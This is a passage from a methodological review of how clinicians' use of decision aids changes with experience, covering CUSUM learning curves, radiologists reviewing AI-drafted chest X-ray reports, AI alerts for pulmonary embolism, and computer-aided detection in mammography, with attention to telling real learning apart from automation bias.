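| 52 weeks | 19 → 29 | 21 → 46 | 27 → 43 |

All 12 peaks moved later, by 10 to 32 cases, although the surgeons were the same. The ranking of the groups also changed. For prostate removal, the 13-week group appeared to learn fastest in the 50-case chart and slowest in the 100-case chart, while the 39-week group did the opposite. Published estimates of the peak for robotic hernia repair range from 43 to 138 cases, and some of the variation may come from how many cases each team plotted.

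Lin and colleagues work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robot, but their main point is arithmetic that anyone can check. They overstate it slightly when they write that the peak always falls around the middle of the curve, because it can fall earlier if learning finishes early. In the invented example, the peak would stay at case 4 no matter how many 20-minute operations followed.

Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, criticised a typical use of the chart. Dimitrovska and colleagues had plotted operating times for a type of keyhole lung surgery and divided the resulting hill-shaped curve into three phases (initial learning, increased competence and experience). But the times had fallen in roughly a straight line, and any such fall produces a hill, so the data did not show where one phase ended and the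 next began.

Rakovich and colleagues also point out that adding 30 minutes to every operation would leave the chart unchanged, because the mean would rise by 30 minutes too. The chart therefore can't show whether a surgeon is fast or slow. In Lin and colleagues' data, the 13-week group averaged 124.5 minutes over their first 50 prostate operations. The other three groups never got down to that time in 100 cases, yet each of their charts has a peak that a researcher could take as the end of learning.

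Rakovich and colleagues recommend fitting a statistical model to the raw times instead. They thought a straight line would fit the lung operation times fairly well, and they could not tell whether the times had stopped falling. A CUSUM chart doesn't show that uncertainty, because it peaks whether or not the surgeon has reached a plateau.

### Comparing each case with a preset standard

Other CUSUM methods avoid the moving peak by comparing each case with a standard chosen in advance. If the surgeon in the example had set herself a target of 21 minutes, her chart would peak at case 4 whether she plotted eight cases or 16.

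Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts come from manufacturing, where the aim was to notice quickly when a process drifted from its target. The ordinary *CUSUM test* starts by assuming that performance is acceptable and gives a signal once enough evidence of failure has built up, which suits an established surgeon whose results might slip. *Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill* explains that the test works badly for beginners because they fail often while learning and keep triggering the signal.

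Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, therefore reversed the test. Their *LC-CUSUM* (LC for learning curve) assumes that the trainee is not yet competent and gives a signal when the evidence shows that she is. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* used it to follow two trainees learning to plan the socket size in hip replacements. The researchers defined a failure rate of 15% as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable, and simulated 10,000 series of 120 procedures to choose the limit that a trainee's score had to cross. A trainee whose true failure rate was 15% had a 94% chance of crossing the chosen limit within 120 procedures.

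In a simple version of such a score, with the same two failure rates, each success adds ln(0.85/0.70), or 0.19, and each failure subtracts ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, so one failure cancels between three and four successes. The score cannot drop below zero. A trainee can cross the limit only after a run of mostly good results, and later cases cannot change the point at which she crossed it.

Researchers have also used LC-CUSUM to track how people learn to read images. In *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training*, an operator learning to map endometriosis needed 20 examinations to reach the required standard for ovarian cysts and 44 for nodules on the ligaments behind the womb. Similarly, a radiologist might take much longer to learn where an AI tool fails on one kind of finding than on another.

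Bouché and colleagues consider LC-CUSUM and regression models the most robust methods they found, although only five of their 216 studies used LC-CUSUM. They note that LC-CUSUM tracks only one aspect of performance. It also needs a definition of failure. For trainees, the definition can rest on a supervisor's opinion. *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* counted a rating of at least three on a four-point scale as a success. For a radiologist working with AI, the obvious failure is a wrong final report, and timing her work does not show whether the report is wrong.

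### Seven batches of chest X-rays

Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Mass General Brigham in Boston, and colleagues studied how radiologists' behaviour changed as they got used to AI-drafted reports. They published *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in September 2025. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven consecutive batches. An AI model called KARA-CXR drafted the findings for each X-ray, and the radiologist could approve or revise the draft. Two other radiologists assessed the drafts' quality, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025).

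The average reading time fell 25%, from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end. Over the same period, *acceptability*, the share of drafts that the radiologists approved without revision, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts for normal films and 52.6% for abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

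Reading time fell by a quarter, but the radiologists had AI drafts both at the start and at the end, so the drop shows how they changed with practice, not how much time the drafts saved. Applied Radiology nevertheless attributes the drop to the AI reports. The radiologists were also getting used to the reporting software and the task, and might have sped up without any AI. To separate these effects, researchers would need a second group of radiologists who read the same batches without drafts.

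This was long exposure by the standards of AI research, far beyond the median of 28 decisions per participant in the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed. But if each radiologist read every film, the experiment amounted to roughly five hours of reading, a small part of a working week.

A CUSUM chart would have made the results look more conclusive than they were. If the average time had fallen by the same amount from each batch to the next, the chart would have peaked at the third and fourth batches. A researcher could then have concluded that radiologists finish learning to work with AI drafts after about 400 films, even though their times were still falling at the end.

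Acceptability, like any agreement rate, can rise because people judge better or because they check less. The radiologists may also just have stopped rewording correct sentences to match their own style, which would be harmless.

A change in case mix is a less likely explanation. Approval rates were 16.3 percentage points higher for normal films than for abnormal ones, so the share of normal films would have had to grow by about 34 points between the first and last batches to explain the whole 5.6-point rise in overall acceptability.

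The extra approvals also cannot explain much of the speed. For every hundred drafts, the radiologists approved about six more than at the start and spent 650 fewer seconds. Skipping those six revisions would save that much time only if each took nearly two minutes, but the average film took under half a minute in total. The radiologists must therefore have been faster at looking at the films, reading the drafts or making the remaining revisions. Only the first two could involve less checking, and the average time does not show how much of the saving came from them.

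Hong and colleagues wrote that radiologists' growing comfort with unmodified drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They called for studies of whether long exposure to AI drafts changes what radiologists are willing to accept.

### Where the saved time comes from

In a larger study, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in their daily work, with AI results visible for two months and hidden for another two. AI shortened the average reading from 14.8 seconds to 13.3, but the saving came entirely from X-rays on which the AI found no abnormality, where the average fell from 13.1 seconds to 10.8. When the AI did find an abnormality, the radiologists took about as long as they did without it (18.6 seconds against 18.4).

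Spending less time on films where the AI found nothing is sensible if the AI rarely misses anything. But when the AI misses a cancer, it doesn't prompt the radiologist to look again, and a radiologist who relied on it too much would have the same reading times as one who relied on it sensibly. Eye-tracking can show which parts of a film a radiologist examined, which reading times can't. In mammography, it has provided some evidence that readers search less when they have AI.

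Practice can also keep changing reading times for much longer than five hours. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced AI for finding lung nodules. The AI worked only on chest scans, so the same 74 radiologists' reports on other scans served as a comparison. Liu and colleagues subtracted the change in drafting time for other scans from the change for chest scans, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

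At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the average drafting time for chest scans fell from 9.22 minutes before AI to 8.46 in the first year and 6.63 in the second. For other scans it stayed between 7.30 and 7.39 minutes. AI therefore saved an estimated 0.70 minutes in the first year and 2.66 in the second. A trial that ended after one year would have measured about a quarter of the second-year saving. At the other hospital, Tsinghua Changgung, drafting took 0.90 minutes longer in the first year, with a confidence interval from 0.28 minutes shorter to 2.08 longer, and there was no second year of data.

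The comparison with other scans rules out a general speeding-up of the department, although the pandemic may have affected chest scans differently. It does not show why the radiologists got faster. Liu and colleagues think the radiologists gained confidence in the AI and stopped repeatedly checking its results. Checking less would be reasonable if the AI was reliable enough, but it also fits the description of automation bias. An earlier study by the same team found that accuracy stayed stable, but it measured accuracy after a senior radiologist had reviewed the reports. That review could have caught errors that the first reader had begun to let through.

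Liu and colleagues also excluded the 3.2% of reports that took less than half a minute to draft, because they regarded such times as probable system artefacts. Many probably were, but a radiologist who submitted the AI's text almost unread would also finish that quickly, so anyone looking for reduced checking should examine those reports before discarding them.

### Checking accuracy as well as speed

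Some studies measure accuracy as well as time, with mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study in which AI-drafted chest X-ray reports cut reading time from 34.2 seconds to 19.8 and helped radiologists find several abnormalities. For example, they detected 90.8% of cases with a widened area around the heart and great vessels, up from 84.3%. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with Generative AI in Chest Radiography* notes that the study's sequential design may also have shortened reading times.

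In a crossover study, five radiologists read 1,861 chest X-rays once alone and once with each of four commercial AI tools, in random order and with two weeks between sessions. The tools made them faster but not consistently more accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*.

In routine care, accuracy is harder to measure. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt, Teague and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI drafts in live use. Across 23,960 X-rays, the drafts reduced average documentation time from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. As one check on quality, the team counted addenda, the notes that radiologists add later to correct a report. Physics World reported 17 addenda for reports written with AI and 16 for those written without it. The similar counts are reassuring only about errors that somebody noticed.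 If a radiologist approves a draft that omits a small tumour, there may be no addendum until the tumour causes symptoms.

Overall accuracy, even when measured well, can hide the fact that radiologists are checking drafts less over time, because most drafts may be right, and on those a radiologist who has stopped checking does as well as a careful one. Researchers need to know how accurate radiologists are when the draft is wrong.

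In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers report on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. They used GPT-4 to insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. The median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the draft. The final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

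This was the right kind of test, but it was far too small to be conclusive. The readers produced only 30 reports from AI drafts, and about 15 of those drafts would have contained planted errors. Even if the readers had corrected all 15, their true rate of missing such errors could have been as high as one in five. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, which would have drawn attention to false alarms but not to findings that the draft had left out. Each reader saw only 20 scans, which left no time to become complacent. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

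Real AI drafts contain enough errors for a larger test. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers judged that 18.5% of AI reports missed a finding, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' reports. The reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. So even if AI drafts were as good as a colleague's reports, reviewers would not accept nearly all of them, and a reader who did would be a cause for concern.

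If KARA-CXR missed findings about as often, around 20 drafts in each batch of 108 films in Hong and colleagues' study would have been wrong. The invented figures below show two ways the share of drafts a radiologist found acceptable could have risen from 54.6% to 60.2%.

| | Approves, of 88 correct drafts | Approves, of 20 wrong drafts | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 53 | 6 | 54.6% |
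| Last batch, better judgement | 62 | 3 | 60.2% |
| Last batch, less checking | 54 | 11 | 60.2% |

Her average reading time could fall from 25.8 seconds to 19.3 because her judgement improves or because she checks less. In the first case she lets through half as many wrong drafts as before, and in the second nearly twice as many.

Reading times are more useful when researchers know which drafts are wrong. A radiologist whose judgement has improved should speed up mainly on correct drafts and still slow down when something does not fit. If she is equally quick with both, she has probably not noticed the difference. Researchers would still need to check her final reports, because she could spend a long time on a wrong draft and then approve it.

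LC-CUSUM could then serve its original purpose. Each wrong draft would be a test, which the radiologist would pass if her final report was correct. Once her score crossed the limit, researchers could switch to the ordinary CUSUM to detect whether she later became careless. If she needed 30 wrong drafts to reach the standard, and 18.5% of drafts were wrong, she would have to read about 160 films, which would take about an hour at 22 seconds each. Establishing the right answer for every film would take much longer, since it might require a panel of experts or a CT scan of the same patient.

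## Five years of AI for lung clots in one hospital system

Most experiments on AI-assisted reading last hours or weeks, but a hospital that uses a tool every day accumulates years of data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analyses 117,063 scans from a large American academic health system, which 389 radiologists at eight sites read for suspected blood clots in the lungs between 2012 and 2024. The three largest sites introduced an AI tool in August and September 2019, and the other five followed between July 2020 and July 2022.

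A *pulmonary embolism* is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those treated appropriately. To look for one, staff inject a dye that makes blood vessels appear white on a CT scan. A clot appears as a dark patch inside a white vessel, and the radiologist has to find it among hundreds of images.

### What the tool shows, and when

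The tool labels each scan as clot or no clot. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey marker.

The new queue order hardly mattered because, for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. She typically began her report straight away and signed it about nine minutes after the alert. The tool therefore worked mainly as a second opinion during the reading, early enough to change the report.

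This timing could have helped researchers measure reliance, which depends on what the radiologist would have decided alone. If the reporting software had saved each draft as it stood when the alert appeared, they would have had a rough record of the radiologist's unaided opinion. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had only the final diagnosis and the times at which radiologists opened, drafted and signed their reports.

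### A sharp fall in rejected flags

Both an AI result and a final diagnosis exist for 53,880 scans. The AI flagged 10.7% of these as showing a clot, and radiologists rejected 16.3% of the flags. They also diagnosed a clot in 1.8% of the scans the AI had not flagged. In all, they overrode the AI about 1,800 times, slightly more than half of them by rejecting a flag.

In the first year after the 2019 launch, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected 12% or 13% (the paper gives both figures), and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had not flagged. A six-month trial that began in 2019 could therefore have recorded more than twice the rejection rate of one that began in 2021.

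A change in case mix does not obviously explain the fall in the rejection rate. Emergency patients' share of scans rose from 56% before the AI was introduced to 75% afterwards, but the rate fell in the same way when Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at emergency scans alone.

The radiologists may have given the AI too little weight at first. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. If the radiologists looking for clots started out the same way, accepting more flags would have helped their patients.

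### How much the radiologists differed

For each year, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ranked the radiologists by the share of flags they rejected. The median share fell steadily from about 20% to zero. At the 95th percentile, among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most, it fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much for a while and then gone back to judging more independently.

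Chance could produce much of this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans in a month when she read any, so she would see about seven flagged scans in a full year. Suppose every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting a flag and saw four flags in a year. Just over half would reject none, making the median 0%, and about one in nine would reject two or more, putting the 95th percentile at 50%. Both results match the figures for year five.

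The rebound could therefore have occurred just because more radiologists read few scans in the later years. Some differences between radiologists are probably real. For example, men rejected 18.0% of flags and women 11.6%, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Repeating the ranking with only the busiest radiologists would show how much of the spread remains.

The software also logged whether radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's preview image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

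| Share of alerts the radiologists hovered over | Share of flags they rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

The least and most engaged radiologists had the same rejection rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the least engaged bypass the alerts and rely on their own reading, while the most engaged examine the AI's evidence and find reasons to reject it.

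Hovering is a crude measure of attention, however. The log records the same one-minute duration for every radiologist, and a radiologist can notice an orange alert without hovering over it. Disagreement may also lead to hovering rather than the reverse, because a radiologist who already disagrees with a flag has more reason to open the preview and see what the AI flagged.

### What follow-up scans can settle

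A second scan might show whether the AI or the clinician was right about the first. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The table shows the results of the second scan, grouped by which of them had found a clot on the first.

| Who found a clot on the first scan | Second scan: neither finds one | Second scan: both find one | Second scan: only the radiologist finds one |
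|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 65.4% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| Only the radiologist | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |

The second scans are not enough to tell whether radiologists were usually right to reject a flag, or usually wrong when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not seen. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36.1% of second scans. Clots can dissolve within weeks, especially with treatment, so a clear second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. A clot on the second scan may also be new.

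The groups are very small too. The percentages correspond to about 26 patients whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected and 48 whose clot only the radiologist had seen. These patients are also unlikely to be typical, because doctors had some reason to scan them again.

Death rates also don't show whether the growing agreement was safe. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% afterwards, a difference about five times its standard error. The rise is weak evidence that the AI did harm, because the pandemic began within months of the first launch and the patients may have changed in other ways.

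### Rival explanations for the fall

Radiologists may have *learned from outcomes*, for instance when a patient whose flag they had rejected came back with a clot. If so, a growing share of the flags they still rejected should have been false alarms. The fall should also have depended on each radiologist's own experience, and come sooner for those who read the most scans.

The published figures show no sign of this link with experience. The 42 busiest radiologists saw about 105 flagged scans each and rejected 16.3% of flags on average. The next 42 saw only about 27 each and rejected 16.6%. If radiologists stayed sceptical until they had seen dozens of flagged scans, the second group would have rejected more. The comparison is rough, because some of the less busy radiologists may have joined late and learned from colleagues what to expect. But it suggests that much of the change happened across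 whole departments at once, which would also be evidence against automation bias growing separately in each radiologist.

If *automation bias* caused the fall, radiologists would have accepted more false alarms as well as more real clots. They would probably also have looked at the AI's evidence less often over the years and deferred more when they were tired. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report hovering only for the whole period, not year by year. Radiologists rejected fewer flags at night than during the day (15.4% against 18.5%), but the differences between shifts were not statistically significant.

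If radiologists had also come to trust the AI when it flagged no clot, they would have found fewer clots on the scans it had not flagged. The average rate at which they found these clots stayed level, which is mild evidence that they had not, but the median radiologist's rate fell sharply.

*Liability* could have a similar effect. A radiologist who rejects a flag leaves a record that the software warned of a clot she did not report. Fear of a lawsuit would make her accept more flags, but would give her no reason to diagnose fewer clots on scans the AI had not flagged. Both liability and learning fit the observed pattern. A sudden fall in rejections after a lawsuit or a new hospital policy would be better evidence that liability played a part, as would a rise in reports that call a clot possible but not certain.

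Sites that started using the AI later may have pulled the average down. The main curve counts years from the first launch in 2019, so its later years include sites where the AI was new. If radiologists at those sites accepted most flags from the start, the average would fall even if no one changed their behaviour. Counting each site's years from its own launch would show whether this happened.

But the later sites cannot fully explain the lower rejection rate. The three original sites supplied about three-quarters of all scans. If they had kept rejecting 30% of flags while the other sites rejected none, the overall rate would have been about 22%, well above the actual 16.3%.

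*Staff turnover* could have the same effect as new sites. Judging by the totals, only 107 of the 187 radiologists who read scans with the AI had also read them before it arrived, and the newcomers may have trained with similar tools elsewhere. If turnover explains the fall, the rejection rates of radiologists who stayed throughout should be roughly flat.

Turnover can distort surveys as well. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, Abed, Hergan and colleagues (2025) surveyed radiologists at University Hospital Salzburg twice after the hospital introduced a clot-detection tool. The share who felt the tool made their reporting more secure rose from 46% to 78%. But 24 radiologists answered the first survey and only nine the second, and some staff had left in between.

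Finally, the *software* may have changed. Over the years, the developer of the tool in the American study integrated it more closely with the queue and the image viewer, although its core functions stayed the same. If a better interface made radiologists accept more flags, the rejection rate should have dropped just after each update. An improved AI model that raised fewer false alarms would also have lowered the rejection rate, even if radiologists judged flags the same way as before.

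The share of scans the AI flagged each year would help distinguish a change in the model from a change in the radiologists. If the AI kept flagging 10.7% of scans while radiologists went from rejecting 30% of its flags to 12%, they would diagnose clots in an extra 1.9% of all scans. Their overall diagnosis rate would rise from roughly 9% to 11%. If the AI had instead become more selective, it would flag a smaller share of scans and the radiologists' diagnosis rate would barely change.

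Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give the share of flagged scans only for the whole period. They saw no clear change in the monthly diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of two percentage points would be hard to see.

Abed and colleagues thought their tool had improved, because the share of clots it detected rose from 84.6% to 90.9% in six months. But each sample contained at most 13 patients with clots, so a single scan could account for the difference.

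A small British experiment kept the readers and the software the same. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject AI results for 180 stored chest X-rays, over ten sessions in three months. At one trust, the readers accepted about 72% of results throughout. At the other, acceptance rose from about 70% to just over 80%.

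The readers did not see the original reports, so they probably did not learn from outcomes. The readers whose acceptance rose were trainees who fitted the sessions around their clinical work, while those at the other trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. Luis and colleagues write in their abstract that the rise suggests automation bias, but they acknowledge in their results that, without the correct diagnoses, it could equally be well-founded trust.

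### What an independent diagnosis would add

Learning and deference can produce the same rejection rate, just as they could produce the same approval rate for AI-drafted X-ray reports. In an invented example, a radiologist sees 100 flagged scans in a year, of which 88 show real clots and 12 are false alarms. Either learning or deference could reduce the number of flags she rejects from 30 to 12.

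| | Real clots rejected, of 88 | False alarms rejected, of 12 | Total flags rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 19 | 11 | 30 | 20 |
| Later year, after learning | 1 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Later year, after deference | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |

A routine log contains only the total. If the radiologist has learned, she now makes two wrong decisions instead of 20. If she has come to defer to the AI, she still makes 20, but she misses fewer clots and ten patients may now get blood-thinning drugs they do not need.

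Experts could tell whether the radiologist had learned or had come to defer to the AI by re-reading a random sample of scans from each year, without seeing the AI's output, the original report or the date. Among 100 flags that she had accepted in the first year, they would expect to find about one false alarm. Among 100 from the later year, they would expect about one if she had learned and about 11 if she had come to defer. They should also re-read some scans that the AI had not flagged, to find clots that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

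This is a modest amount of work compared with the 53,880 scans in the log, and some hospitals already do something similar. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study of 16 radiologists, found that few hospitals had robust monitoring, but periodic manual reviews of past cases were popular.

A high agreement rate cannot replace such a review, because it does not show who was right when the AI and the radiologists disagreed. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) covers 32,501 scans from 18 months at Northwell Health, where the AI and the radiologists agreed on 93.75% of positive scans.

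Researchers can save work by re-reading only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI's output on the stored scans of 3,316 patients with the original reports. In 62 patients, the AI found a clot that was not in the report, and reviewers confirmed it in 60 of them. The AI raised so few false alarms that radiologists who rejected 12% of its flags would have missed dozens of clots.

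A hospital therefore cannot tell whether a 12% rejection rate is too high or too low until it knows how many of the AI's flags are false. Re-reading the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed helps, but it misses false alarms that the radiologist accepted out of deference to the AI, because those are logged as agreement.

The experts must also be independent of the AI. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, followed Beijing Anzhen Hospital for three years after it introduced AI for finding lung nodules. They judged junior radiologists' reports by senior radiologists' corrections. The seniors changed the nodule findings in 4.7% of reports before the AI was introduced, and in 7.2%, 8.4% and 6.1% in the three years after, with no significant trend over those three years.

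The senior radiologists could also see the AI's markings, so the apparently stable performance may be misleading. If juniors and seniors had both come to defer to the AI, the seniors would have found little to correct.

Even an independent expert cannot show what the radiologist would have decided without the alert. A more direct test would be to hide the AI's output on some scans at random, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to get closer to an answer with the data they have. In this hospital system, chance may largely determine which radiologist reads a patient's scan. If so, each radiologist's patients should include about the same share of real clots, and differences in diagnosis rates would reflect the radiologists rather than their patients. Combining these differences with the AI's staggered launch dates could show how the AI affected both the radiologists' skill and their willingness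 to risk a false alarm.

### How radiologists describe learning a tool's errors

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI for chest X-rays every day for four years. The radiologists described learning the AI's typical mistakes, such as mistaking nipple shadows, heart-monitor leads or bone for disease. One said that with use "we learn where it often gets things wrong", and that she checks those findings more carefully. Radiologists also moved faster through the kinds of cases the AI handled well.

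Several interviewees described a routine that should protect against automation bias. They read the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then return to any area where the two differ. But one radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it. Another thought that newly qualified doctors were more likely to trust it without question.

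These accounts show that users can learn an AI's errors, but not how commonly they do. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong chose experienced users, who may be better at it than most, and people are poor at recognizing their own automation bias. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about AI for brain bleeds, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Such answers may reflect how radiologists think they should behave more than how they behave late in a busy shift.

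The interviews do suggest a more precise test to run on the lung clot records. In Salzburg, the AI's false alarms most often came from lymphatic tissue or places where a blood vessel divides, and it tended to miss small clots and clots on scans with badly timed dye. A radiologist who had learned this would keep rejecting doubtful flags at those two sites while accepting more flags elsewhere. She would also search harder when the AI flagged nothing on a scan with badly timed dye. A radiologist who had only come to defer to the AI more would accept more flags of every kind.

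## Mammography readers and computer prompts, from early detection software to current AI

Breast radiologists started working with computer prompts about two decades before the hospitals in the lung clot study installed their AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approved *computer-aided detection* (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. CAD software marks places on the image that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs further tests. CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

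### Early gains from reading twice

In the early clinical studies, a radiologist recorded one interpretation of each mammogram without CAD, then a second after looking at the software's marks. In 2001, Freer and Ulissey reported that CAD had increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%. The share of women *recalled* (called back for further tests) rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. According to CancerNetwork, the study covered 12,860 women, and Freer told a radiology conference that no other new technology had raised the detection rate by 20% at once. Screening finds cancer in about 4 of every 1,000 women, so the increase was roughly ten cancers.

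Reading twice also differs from how most radiologists would use CAD in a busy clinic. The radiologist has to search the whole mammogram before she sees any marks, so she cannot leave part of the search to the software. If she also never drops a suspicion just because CAD left it unmarked, the second reading can only add to the cancers she detects. Because she knows the marks are coming, she may read less carefully the first time, which would make CAD look more useful than it is. *Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used the same order of reading for 21,349 mammograms, so its larger sample did not remove these problems.

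### CAD in community practice

In April 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a much less encouraging study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They analysed the records of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002 (Ridley, 2007, *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during those years. Their radiologists then recalled more women and ordered 19.7% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers.

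Lehman and colleagues studied a larger and more recent group of 323,973 women who had digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009. In this study, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. The table compares the two studies. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous.

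| | Fenton's seven facilities, before CAD | Fenton's seven facilities, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 84% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

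Neither difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. In both studies, radiologists found more DCIS with CAD but not more invasive cancer. Some other studies had more favorable results for CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes one from 2008 in which CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity but also slightly increased recalls.

None of these studies randomised the use of CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial, randomised 31,057 women, but it compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. The trial could show whether CAD might replace the second reader, but not how it changed the first reader's decisions.

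Radiologists had good reason to start ignoring the software's marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, it would reveal one otherwise missed cancer for every 1,000 women screened while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who read 2,000 mammograms a year would therefore have to find about two valuable marks among 4,000 to 8,000 false ones.

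### Had the readers not yet learned to use it?

CAD's defenders argued that Fenton's team had studied beginners. A commentary in Diagnostic Imaging noted that the facilities had used CAD for only two to 25 months, and compared the study to judging the safety of driving by teenagers' accidents. An editorial in the journal that published the study had also named the time needed to adjust to CAD as a possible flaw. Ramsay and colleagues had heard the same argument from enthusiasts for new operations, who said it was still too early for a fair test.

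Fenton replied to Ridley that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that a learning curve that long would itself matter. Fenton added that excluding the first three months at each facility did not substantially change the results. The team had also fitted models in which the effect of CAD could fade with time, and found no evidence that it did.

These checks are much better at detecting changes in false alarms than in missed cancers. The seven facilities read about 31,000 mammograms with CAD, but only 156 came from women with cancer. A clear fall in needless recalls would have been easy to see among so many healthy women, but a gradual change in sensitivity would have been hard to detect among 156 cancers.

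Lehman and colleagues also repeated their analysis without each radiologist's first year with CAD, and none of their results changed. A poor first year is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large benefit, but a smaller learning effect could have gone undetected. Suppose a quarter of the CAD readings came from radiologists' first years, and the recall rate in those years was one percentage point higher than later. Excluding them would lower the overall rate by only 0.25 points. Comparing the first year directly with the second and third would have been a better test.

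Fenton's study found extra recalls, but Lehman's later study did not. Radiologists as a group may have learned to dismiss false marks, even if individual radiologists did not do so in their first year of using the software. But Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms rather than film, and developers had updated the software between the two studies, so we can't tell whether the readers or the technology changed.

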